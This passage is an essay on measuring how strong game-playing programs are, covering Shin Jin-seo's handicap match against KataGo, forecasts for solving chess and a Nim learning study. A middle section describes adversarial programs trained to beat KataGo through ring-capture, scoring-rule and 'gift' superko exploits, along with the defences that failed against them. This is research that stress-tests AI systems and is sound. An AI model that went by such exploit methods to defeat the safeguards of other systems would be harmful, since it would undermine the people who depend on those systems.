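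The gap also depends on the game. In 1992 Tinsley scored 20.5 out of 39 against Chinook, a lead of only 18 Elo points. Such leads are small in checkers because strong players draw most of their games. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues note, the random element can make the gap between two players smaller than their results against a third player would suggest. So the leads of 301 points for Ataraxos and 241 for AlphaGo don't show that Ataraxos was further ahead of humans.

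A rating gap does not measure distance from perfect play, since the gap would be zero between two perfect checkers players and also between two equally bad beginners.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's match against Lee, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, which many regard as the strongest Go program. Shin won 2–1, but he started each game with two stones already on the board.

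Shin Jin-seo himself chose the two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would have given him the advantage. The time limits also favored him. Shin had five hours plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026).

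| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

In the first game, KataGo made a second move that people rarely play. Shin thought it might have been a mistake worth about one point, but it made a month of preparation useless. He lost five stones in a corner midway through the game and resigned when he was almost 29 points behind.

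He changed his plan for the second game. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, he followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to complicate the game. He had promised to avoid fighting, but he cut through a large group of KataGo's stones in the centre and won the resulting battle. In the third game he concentrated on territory, and the analysis software's estimate of his winning chances never fell below 95%.

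Chosun Online reports that Shin had put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* adds that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones. Other experts would have regarded one win as a success, and some analysts thought a human might need six stones.

How badly Shin's forecast failed depends on whether the 10% referred to each game or to the series. If he meant each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three was only 2.8%. If he meant the series, the forecast implied about a 20% chance in each game, and events with a 10% probability happen fairly often. Three games are too few to establish his chance of winning each game, because two wins are compatible with any value between about 21% and 94%. Shin told The Korea Times that he couldn't say with confidence that he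 would consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

The broadcast software had put his chances at 99% when the games began, assuming that both sides would play about as well as the program. Shin estimated 10%, taking into account that one of the players was human and would not play that well.

### Headlines without the handicap

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* didn't mention Shin's two-stone handicap in its headline or opening lines. It reported that on 21 July Shin had become the first human to defeat KataGo, but he had already beaten it two days earlier, and amateurs had beaten it before that without a handicap. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* explained the handicap in the article, but its headline compared the result with Lee's match, which was played on even terms. The headline in 羊城晚报 said only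 that Shin had beaten KataGo. The headline of Son's article about the first game mentioned the handicap, which made Shin's defeat look worse.

Shin accepted a handicap on the grounds that he couldn't win an even game, which implies that machines are still stronger than humans at Go. A reader who saw only the headlines about his wins could easily conclude that humans had caught up. Shin also said that his result didn't compare with the one game Lee won against AlphaGo.

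### What a handicap can measure

When one player always wins, we learn very little from more even games. If Shin lost 20 even games in a row to KataGo, we would know only that the gap was more than about 290 Elo points. A handicap makes the result uncertain again. The number of handicap stones with which Shin wins half his games measures the gap between him and the program.

The 2–1 result suggests that this number is about two, and it counts against the prediction of six. A longer series could estimate the number more accurately by reducing the handicap whenever the human wins and increasing it whenever the program wins. Organizers could adjust the handicap in points, since a whole stone is a large step.

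The answer would apply only to those conditions. KataGo would presumably play better with more than 20 seconds a move. It may also be poorly suited to giving a handicap. Shin remarked that it didn't take desperate risks when it was behind, as a human giving a handicap normally would. A program that chooses its moves by assuming its opponent will reply as well as it would itself is unlikely to set traps.

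Human players also improve. Park thought that even three stones would have been difficult for people who hadn't spent ten years learning from AI. Chosun Online reports an estimate that today's KataGo would have to give the 2016 AlphaGo three stones for an even game. If Shin really needs only two, he may now be slightly stronger than the program that beat Lee. This is a rough inference from an informal rating and three games, and handicaps don't always add up neatly. But it does mean that humans can later catch up with a program that was superhuman in the year of its match.

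### Why a handicap gives no distance from perfect play

In Go, a mistake is a move that gives away some of the points a position is worth under perfect play. In a game where Shin has a head start, his final margin must therefore be:

value of the head start − points lost by Shin's mistakes + points lost by KataGo's mistakes

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. If his head start was worth 18 points, he lost 13.5 more points through mistakes than KataGo did. He might have lost 14 points while the program lost half a point, or 60 while it lost 46.5. The score would be the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the program played almost perfectly or far from it. In the third game the difference was only 6.5 points, although a player who is ahead may deliberately give up a few points for safety.

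Even the 18 points are an estimate, because full-size Go is unsolved. Figures in reports of the match range from 17 to 18.5.

Losing with a handicap can show that a player is far from perfect. Shin lost the first game despite his head start, so his mistakes in that game must have added up to at least the value of the head start. If KataGo can give the 2016 AlphaGo three stones and still win half the games, then AlphaGo's mistakes in each game it loses must add up to at least the value of three stones. Showing the same about KataGo would require a player strong enough to give it stones and still win.

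## Beating every opponent: programs that outplay champions and still lose

A strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, has given a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and won. The bot's mistakes in that game must have lost it at least the value of those stones, which is normally enough for a professional to beat anyone, human or machine. Pelrine had learned a plan that programs of this kind handle badly. He isn't a stronger player than Shin Jin-seo, who lost a game to KataGo in 2026 despite starting with two stones.

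His win is a reason to say that a program has mastered a game only if no opponent can beat it reliably, however strangely that opponent plays. This is a stricter test than beating the champion. An amateur who can win most games by following instructions understands something about the game that the program gets wrong.

A match result, unlike a weak solution, covers only the opponents who took part. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one kind of position, which comes up in one ordinary game in a thousand. A 20-game match has only about a 2% chance of including such a position, and the chance doesn't pass 50% until about 700 games. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can aim for that kind of position in every game.

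### Training an opponent for one purpose

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself, while the adversary learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, which couldn't adapt. When the adversary looked ahead, it used its own neural network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's inner workings. It began by playing random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

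The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, so KataGo got no points for that area under the computer rules used. KataGo passed without capturing the stones, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without any search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

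They repeated the training against the corrected program, and the new adversary found a weakness in how KataGo plays Go. The adversary builds a small, safe group of stones in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere instead of rescuing the ring, and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the adversary captures the ring.

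The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo without the passing correction. A "visit" is one step of the search KataGo runs before choosing a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour even on high-end home hardware. The adversary used 600 visits. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 83%, all of which is above half.

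Researchers calculated Cepheus's exploitability at poker. Nobody can do this for a program at full-size Go, but the program's score against an adversary gives a minimum. If the players alternate colours, a perfect player scores at least 50% against anyone. KataGo, at 4,096 visits, scored 2.7% against the adversary, so its exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points. Failing to find an adversary would not show that exploitability was low, because a better search might still find one.

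### A bad player that beats a very good one

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the adversary convincingly, according to the researchers' page *Human games*. Yet by the Elo formula, the adversary's score of 97.3% against KataGo puts it 623 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human. The adversary chose its moves against Wang as if he would play like KataGo, which the researchers list as a flaw in the test. Still, his win shows that the adversary isn't good at Go in general.

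The Elo system ranks players on a single scale, so it can't describe three players who beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No one could have predicted KataGo's losses to the adversary from the rating it earned against ordinary opponents.

Pelrine, a coauthor of the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary by the researchers, dates his first win to 2022. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. The blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts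 his strength at roughly that of an international master in chess, so the attack still requires considerable skill.

Other people have since used it against several more programs. The adversary itself, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player who loses to novices should have almost no chance against either program.

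### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in the comments on the blog post. A group of stones survives only while it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so a natural way to count liberties is to send a running total along the chain of stones. This works if the chain has ends, but in a ring the total can keep going round and count the same liberties repeatedly, which makes the ring look safer than it is.

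When Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the error disappeared. He also estimated that such large rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo had little chance to learn a better method. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games, again by capturing a ring. The neighbour-to-neighbour design therefore can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent who punishes the mistake.

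### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks that had more of this training. They also tried their own defence, in which a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds.

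The table gives the results for these defences. One figure, the 27%, comes from the researchers' summary *Beyond the Board*.

| Network under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
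| May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally take one back, but the adversary has arranged the position so that recapturing would recreate an earlier board, which the superko rule forbids. KataGo gives away the stones even though its network receives information about which moves superko forbids.

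Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported the 91% and 81% figures without the search settings. Both come from games at 512 visits, a setting at which Tseng and colleagues still consider the program superhuman, but the new adversary's 81% fell to 4% when the program had eight times as many visits. The defences therefore made attacks harder, although none withstood every new adversary. Training against a known attack took relatively little computation. So did finding a new one, since the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much computation to train as the network it beat.

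The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't establish whether the version Shin played two years later has the same weakness. But so many patches had failed by then that a determined search would very likely find some weakness.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually easy to exploit, but a result from a card game suggests that the problem extends beyond Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for Legends of Code and Magic. Some programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a program that had learned to exploit them. The experiment used only one training run for each defending program, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

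### Nim: a complete rule that a program failed to learn

Nobody knows perfect play in full-size Go, so we can't count how many positions KataGo gets wrong. Researchers can count a program's mistakes in Nim, because Charles Bouton published a complete rule for perfect play in 1901. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

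To use the rule, split each heap into different powers of two. With heaps of 1, 3 and 5:

- 1 = 1
- 3 = 2 + 1
- 5 = 4 + 1

There are three ones, one two and one four. A player wants to leave an even number of each, so the winning move here is to take three counters from the heap of 5. That leaves heaps of 1, 3 and 2, which split into two ones and two twos.

Any move from an all-even position changes only one heap, so it makes at least one of the counts odd. From any other position, a player can make all the counts even by choosing a heap that contains the largest power with an odd count, removing that power, and adjusting the smaller powers in that heap as needed. The empty board is all even, so a player who makes the counts even on every turn will eventually take the last counter.

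In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis tested whether a program modeled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, could learn to play Nim. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to choose a move. The program started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the researchers then added heaps of 11 and 13.

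| Heaps | Possible positions | How often the network identified the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the network did hardly better than chance at identifying the winner or suggesting a move. An ordinary computer could solve all 645,120 positions by backward induction in seconds.

Even with five heaps, the program had serious gaps. It played the opening correctly, giving 97.9% of its initial preference to the winning move. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9, and the network put 97.4% on taking eight. Because the search concentrates on moves the network rates highly, it tried the winning move only about nine times in more than four million simulated lines of play.

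Zhou and Riis found a similar failure in chess. Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves during a game against Stockfish, and still couldn't find it after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say a conventional chess search would typically find it almost at once.

Zhou and Riis tested whether the network caused the difficulty in Nim by replacing it with tables that stored a separate entry for every position. After the same training with five heaps, the tables chose winning moves about twice as accurately as the network. But they were no better at identifying the winner, so the network explains only part of the difficulty. Zhou and Riis also tried a version in which each player owns certain heaps and the best strategy is always to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. They conclude that odd and even counts are the obstacle,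 but this test is weak evidence because "take one" is a much simpler rule than Bouton's.

The study used one kind of network, and others may do better. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a network that also sees the previous position can learn how to respond to the opponent's last move. The 2026 result therefore shows that a particular kind of learning program can play a completely solved game badly, not that machines can't learn Nim. A short program that applies Bouton's rule would never lose from a winning position.

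Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if its play amounts to a weak solution, and an expert if it amounts to a strong one. Their example is a game with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player should take both counters from the heap of two. After that, every move removes one heap, so neither player can change the result. A program can become a champion by memorizing that first move, but to judge other positions from this game it must tell whether the number of heaps is odd or even.

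However, they measured champion strength by rating the program against its own earlier versions, and a program can improve against those while remaining vulnerable to other opponents.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) finds a similar gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp. Programs with high win rates still failed to follow the exact lines that perfect play requires. Training with more information from exact solutions reduced the gap substantially, but this isn't possible for unsolved games.

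### Whether contrived losses should count

One objection is that this doesn't threaten machines' superiority at Go. Large rings almost never arise in normal play, and it took a specially trained program to discover the trick. Someone who wants to study with KataGo or play an ordinary game against it cares about its average strength. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

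The rarity of these positions doesn't excuse the losses, because the opponent helps decide which positions arise. An attacker can produce a ring in game after game, and Pelrine did so by hand. According to the blog post, players have always prepared for particular opponents. If someone used a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's openings and then beat him with it, we would credit them with the win. One commenter replied that it would be less clear who had won if the challenger had practised against a perfect copy of Carlsen millions of times. But Pelrine had to remember the idea and apply it himself in new positions, which seems much closer to ordinary preparation than to letting a computer choose the moves.

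A better objection is that the criterion is too strict. A program that no opponent could beat would have to play as well as a weak solution. No program can play Go perfectly, so every Go program must have some line of play that defeats it. Human champions would also fail this test, although a person who lost to the same trick twice would probably change something, which a frozen program can't do.

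Tseng and colleagues use less demanding standards. They ask whether a program avoids game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make, whether finding an attack takes a lot of computation, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching for longer. In their tests, KataGo did not meet the first standard and had mixed results on the other two. This assessment seems more useful than just calling KataGo beatable.

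The blog post was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*. Commenters objected that nobody had ever solved Go, so the author changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs. Whether the new title is right depends on the opponents. KataGo would likely outscore the best humans if they played it normally, but the 2022 version would probably lose a long series to a strong player who had learned Pelrine's method.

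Suppose someone predicted in 2017 that no human would ever again win an even game against a leading Go program. Pelrine's wins make that prediction false as worded. If the forecaster meant only players who had not studied an attack on the program, those wins don't contradict it. The forecaster has to say which meaning applies before anyone finds an attack.

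## How the criterion moves the date

In chess, machines met the criterion of beating the world champion in 1997, but they may not meet the criterion of finding a perfect strategy this century. The table gives the year in which each of eight games met each criterion. "Not met" means that, as of October 2026, nobody had shown that the game met the criterion.

| Game | Value proved | Weakly solved | Strongly solved | Best humans beaten | No opponent can exploit it | Years from beaten to weakly solved |
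|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1988 | 1988 | 1995 | no landmark match | 1988 | none |
| Checkers | 2007 | 2007 | not met | 1994 | 2007 | 13 |
| Othello | 2023 | 2023 | not met | 1997 | 2023 | 26 |
| Limit hold'em, two players | within a narrow range, 2015 | essentially, 2015 | not well defined | 2008 | very nearly, 2015 | 7 |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | 1940s | not met | not met | no landmark match | not met | none |
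| Chess | not met | not met | not met | 1997 | not met | 29 so far |
| Go, 19 × 19 | not met | not met | not met | 2016 | not met | 10 so far |
| Stratego | not met | not met | not well defined | 2025 | not met | 1 so far |

Some of these years could reasonably be different. The table counts checkers as beaten from 1994, when Chinook took the man-machine title. According to *Checkers Is Solved*, Chinook was much stronger than every human player by 1996, and counting from then would shorten the gap to 11 years. For limit hold'em, the table uses Polaris's 2008 match win against professionals. In 2007, New Atlas reported that professionals had narrowly beaten Schaeffer's poker program.

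A program with a weak solution is also safe against every opponent, so those two columns match for the solved games. Limit hold'em meets both criteria only approximately, which helps explain why its gap is the shortest.

The three completed gaps average about 15 years. Adding that average to the date of Deep Blue's win would have given a forecast of 2012 for solving chess. The average is misleading because it includes only games that researchers have solved, which tend to be the easier ones. Chess has now remained unsolved for longer after its champion's defeat than Othello did.

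A game is sometimes solved before a program beats the best human players at it. Mathematicians knew who wins at Hex before anyone had written a program that could play it, and Connect Four was solved without any famous match. The order can also depend on board size. Müller dates the first solution of 5 × 5 Go to 2003, 13 years before AlphaGo beat Lee on the full board.

### What sets the pace

A single idea can be enough to prove a game's value, as it was for Hex. Nobody found such an idea for checkers or Othello, so their values became known only when someone finished a search. A game therefore meets this criterion when someone finds such an idea or finishes a search, whichever comes first.

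Finding a strategy usually takes a large computation, so faster machines and more efficient searches both bring the date forward. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) reports that Schaeffer suspended the checkers project in 1997 because he thought computers lacked the speed and memory to take it further. In 2001, his team repeated seven years of database work in a month, which was 84 times faster. If computers doubled in speed every two years, those in 2001 would have been 64 times faster than when the project began in 1989, but less than six times faster than when the team first finished those databases in 1996. Faster processors probably don't explain all of the improvement.

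Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. In *Pentago is a First Player Win*, Irving (2014) found the value of all 3 × 10¹⁵ Pentago positions in four hours on a Cray supercomputer. The program had to keep two stages of the calculation in memory at once, which would have taken 213 terabytes without compression. Compressing the data used about 29% of the computing time. The processors also had to request data from one another just before they needed it, which complicated the program. Irving says four times as much memory would have made this unnecessary.

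Strength in matches depends more on learning methods and on how much someone will invest in them. In March 2012 a program called Zen beat a top-grade Go professional with a head start of four stones. Hsu wrote in October 2015 that Go programs had made no major breakthrough since 2012. Five months later, AlphaGo beat Lee with no head start. If processor speed doubled every two years, it would have increased only about fourfold between the two matches, so most of the progress must have come from new methods and Google DeepMind's larger budget.

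These methods help a player much more than a solver. Müller explains that a player can consider only a few promising moves for each side, while a solver must consider every move by the side it is trying to prove lost. Suppose that each position has 30 legal moves, of which three are promising. A player who looks 10 single moves ahead examines 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lines. A solver that always guesses its own best move must still check every reply on the opponent's five turns, which makes 30⁵ = 24.3 million lines. If they look 20 moves ahead, the solver must check about 170,000 times as many lines as the player. A neural network can improve the solver's guesses, but it also takes time to evaluate each position, and Müller considers this the main obstacle to using such networks for solving.

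Unless someone has proved the result, the date recorded for a program becoming safe from every opponent depends on how hard people have tested it. Go programs had looked unbeatable for six years when Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 2022. If nobody had tried, the table might list 2016 or 2017 as the date Go met this criterion. More testing can only rule out such a date. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much effort people will put into finding attacks as well as how good the programs will be.

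### Why the number of positions is a poor guide

Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) surveyed solved games to find out which characteristics matter most in solving a game. They concluded that decision complexity, roughly the number of decisions a solution has to contain, is more important than the number of positions.

They also found that solving took less effort when the first player had a strong initiative, as in qubic and go-moku. Renju, a game related to go-moku, shows the effect. It uses the same board and has about as many positions, but forbids some of the first player's strongest moves. The first player still wins, but the first solution of renju was almost six times as large as the one for go-moku, according to figures collected by Heule and Rothkrantz. Different people produced the two solutions, so some of the difference may come from their methods.

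We can compare games by the power to which we must raise the number of positions to get the size of the solution. An exponent of 1 means the solution covers every position, and 0.5 means it covers about the square root of that number. These exponents use Heule and Rothkrantz's figures for the first published solutions. In Domineering, one player places dominoes horizontally and the other vertically.

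| Game | Positions | Positions in the solution | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-moku | 10¹⁰⁵ | 138,790 | 0.05 |
| Qubic | 10³⁰ | 2,929 | 0.12 |
| Domineering, 8 × 8 | 10¹⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁸ | 0.58 |
| Nine men's morris | 10¹⁰ | 7.8 × 10⁹ | 0.99 |
| Awari | 10¹² | 8.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.00 |

The exponents cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the number of positions alone is a poor predictor of the size of a solution. *Checkers Is Solved* similarly notes that every game solved earlier had relatively few positions, low decision complexity, or both. Checkers has a moderate number of positions but high decision complexity, because strong play takes a lot of skill, and solving it took 18 years.

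Heule and Rothkrantz dispute the survey's wider scheme, which sorted games into four groups by the number of positions and the size of the game tree. By both measures awari should have been solvable by any method, but it was still unsolved at the time of the survey. Heule and Rothkrantz argue that solvability depends on which solving techniques work on a particular game, and they admit that finding this out takes time and effort. Decision complexity has the same drawback for a forecaster, because nobody knows how small a game's solution can be until someone has made serious progress towards finding one.

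### Chess as an illustration

The calculation below extends the checkers and Othello results to chess. It illustrates how much the assumptions matter, and its dates are not forecasts.

A forecast of when chess will be solved starts with the number of legal positions. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp estimates this number from a sample of two million random positions. For each one, he and his helpers either constructed a game that leads to it or proved that no such game exists. They then used the share of legal positions in the sample to estimate the total. In the forum thread *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp gives the result as (4.822 ± 0.028) × 10⁴⁴, so the sampling error is below 1%.

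Checkers and Othello provide a basis for estimating how many of these positions a proof would require searching. In checkers, Schaeffer's team searched about 10¹⁴ of the 5 × 10²⁰ positions, which is roughly the total raised to the power 0.68. In Othello, Takizawa searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ of an estimated 10²⁸, for an exponent of 0.65. With those exponents, a proof for chess would require searching between 1.0 × 10²⁹ and 1.7 × 10³⁰ positions.

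The smaller search is about 70 billion times as large as the one for Othello. The computing power available for such a project would have to double about 36 times to match that increase, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion, and 40 times for the larger search. If it doubles every two years from 2023, it will be enough for the smaller search in 2095 and the larger one in 2103.

Two other assumptions give very different dates. One is that a search has to examine only the square root of the number of positions. The other is that someone has to work out every position, as Irving did for Pentago in 2014.

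| Assumption | Positions to process | Doublings | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 2.2 × 10²² | 14 | 2051 |
| Othello's exponent | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 36 | 2095 |
| Checkers' exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | 40 | 2103 |
| Every position | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 97 | 2208 |

The square-root assumption has little support. An ideally ordered search examines about the square root of the number of nodes in the game tree, not of the number of positions, and for chess even that square root is far larger than the total number of positions. The assumption might still be right if someone found shortcuts that neither checkers nor Othello allowed.

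Working out every position would also be impossible because there would be nowhere to store the results. The checkers databases hold 154 positions per byte. At that density, a complete table for chess would need about 3 × 10⁴² bytes. Even at one byte per silicon atom, the table would fill a lump of silicon about 50 kilometres across. The 2208 date depends on storage keeping up with processing, which no known technology could achieve.

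### How far the assumptions can move the result

The exponent comes from only two games, both of which have been solved. Games with larger exponents are harder to solve and so less likely to be in the sample, so the estimated date for chess is probably too early. If the exponent for chess were 0.8, for example, the date would move to 2140. The search figures for the two games also measure different things. The checkers figure leaves out the 39 trillion positions in the endgame databases, while the Othello figure is the program's own count of its search. Adding the databases would hardly change the exponent for checkers, though.

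Chess also lacks the limited length of Othello and the compulsory captures of checkers. In a 2003 article that ChessBase reprinted in *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007), Jonathan O'Connor wrote that Chinook could regularly use its databases to work out the result of a game by move five. Chess programs often couldn't do the same at move 40.

*Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (Regan, 2010) gives a more general reason for doubt. Nobody knows a much better way to decide whether White can win from a single endgame position than to work backwards through every position with the same pieces. In one example, White needs 99 moves to force checkmate, and both kings move all over the board along the way, so the search can't stay within a small group of positions.

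Regan also describes a shortcut that fails, which is to store only the positions where mate is 10, 20, 30 or 40 single moves away. A program at distance 29 should then need to look only nine moves ahead to find a stored position at distance 20. But Black can play an inferior move that shortens the game, jumping from distance 24 to 17, for example, and skipping 20. The program then reaches its search limit before it finds a stored position.

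The date also depends on which positions are counted. Tromp's count is precise, but most legal positions contain several promoted pieces and would never come up in a sensible game. Gourion proved that there are fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ arrangements if no pawn has been promoted. With that number, the same calculation gives a date between 2064 and 2071. But the opponent may promote whenever the rules allow it, and a proof has to cover those moves too. The right number is probably between the two counts.

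Computing power may also not double every two years. A reader's comment under Regan's article quotes Intel's chief executive as saying in 2015 that doubling took closer to two and a half years. That would move the estimate to between 2113 and 2123. But the search for Othello was about 15,000 times as large as the one for checkers, which is almost 14 doublings in 16 years. If record searches kept growing that quickly, chess would be within reach between about 2065 and 2070. Such growth needs larger budgets as well as faster chips, so it may not last.

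Future projects could have larger budgets than the Othello work did. Takizawa did much of that work under a company rule that lets employees spend a fifth of their time on their own projects. The computation took roughly 1,300 core-years, which 100,000 cores could complete in less than five days. If chess needed only a square-root search, and each position took as long as in Othello, the job would take about 19 million core-years. A machine with ten million cores could finish it in two years, so solving chess would not have to wait until 2051.

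Better algorithms can matter as much as money. Every tenfold reduction in the search removes 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years. The solver for 7 × 7 Hex became about 700 times faster in seven years, and the same improvement for chess would bring the date forward by 19 years. A few such improvements would move the estimate from the 2090s to the middle of the century. But the shortcuts found for 7 × 7 Hex didn't make 11 × 11 Hex solvable, and nobody knows how many remain to be found in chess.

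The calculation is therefore better evidence about 2030 than about 2095. A method like those used for checkers and Othello would need billions of times as much computation, more than any plausible budget and hardware will provide in the next few years. An earlier solution would require a much better way to search. After mid-century, the forecast date depends mainly on the assumptions.

### What researchers have said about solving chess

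Schaeffer has refused to name a year for solving chess. In *Checkers Is Solved*, his team expected chess to remain unsolved "for a long time" unless someone invented new technology. He told IEEE Spectrum that even an attempt would need a breakthrough such as quantum computing, but that he had learned to "never underestimate the advances in technology". A reader's comment under Aaronson's *Checkers solved* quotes him as saying that people had often asked him for a date, and that he would say only that it would take a very long time without a fundamental breakthrough.

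By 2015 he was slightly more definite. In a passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Will computers solve chess?* (2015), he says that "we are certainly not going to solve chess in my lifetime" and repeats that solving it would take a real change in technology. According to the same passage, the hardest game solved by computer had become 100 million times more complex in two decades. If that pace continued from Othello, the hardest solved game would have as many positions as chess in about 2065. The trend holds only if we leave out go-moku, which has far more positions than chess and was solved in the 1990s.

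Takizawa was a little more hopeful after solving Othello. He speculated that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, given how many people play it and the size of its search space. But he thought this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as more computing power. Regan set a nearer goal of extending the endgame databases to eight, nine, ten or more pieces.

O'Connor's article compares chess with checkers instead of giving a date. He calculated that a computer that could solve checkers in a nanosecond would need 3,000 years to solve chess, assuming 10⁴⁰ positions for chess and 10²⁰ for checkers. With Tromp's number for chess and the exact count for checkers, the result is about 30 million years. The comparison also assumes that the work grows in proportion to the number of positions, which wasn't true of checkers or Othello.

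Only one of these sources gives a specific date by which chess would be solved, and the origin of that date is doubtful. The forum thread *How long it will take a Super Computer to solve chess?* quotes an encyclopedia text according to which chess would be solved "before 2250" if computing power keeps growing exponentially. It links to Regan's article, but Regan doesn't mention that date.

The date may come from Claude Shannon's estimate that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move in chess. In 2017 a reader commenting on Regan's article assumed that computers double in power every year from 1949, and concluded that after about 300 years they could finish that calculation in a year. Since 10⁹⁰ is about 2²⁹⁹, this takes 299 doublings, which gives 2248. If that is the source, "before 2250" assumes that a program would examine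 every line separately, even when many lines lead to the same position. The date also depends heavily on annual doubling. If power doubled every two years, it would be 2547.

All these estimates concern a strategy, which requires a search. In the same forum thread, member Graham Laight expected mathematicians rather than programmers to solve chess. He thought an unbeatable program would probably come first and a mathematical proof of a draw later. His view doesn't imply a date, because the proof depends on someone having an idea.

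AI systems improved rapidly at mathematics in 2026. This probably matters most for proofs of a game's value, where progress has depended more on ideas than on computing power. Such systems might also find better ways to prune a search, which would help with strategies, but they would have to shrink the search by a factor of many billions to make solving chess feasible soon. A proof of the value alone might not need the search. Nobody knows whether chess has such a proof that is short enough for a person or a machine to find.

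## How past forecasts of each kind turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast that someone will solve chess in 2095, but many shorter forecasts about games have come due. The most useful set covers both solving games and beating people at them. Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg (1991), in *Which games will survive?*, published predictions they had made in 1990 about how well computers would play 15 games in the year 2000. They put each game on one of five levels:

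- Solved.
- Over champion: programs are significantly stronger than the human world champion.
- World champion: programs are about as strong as the champion.
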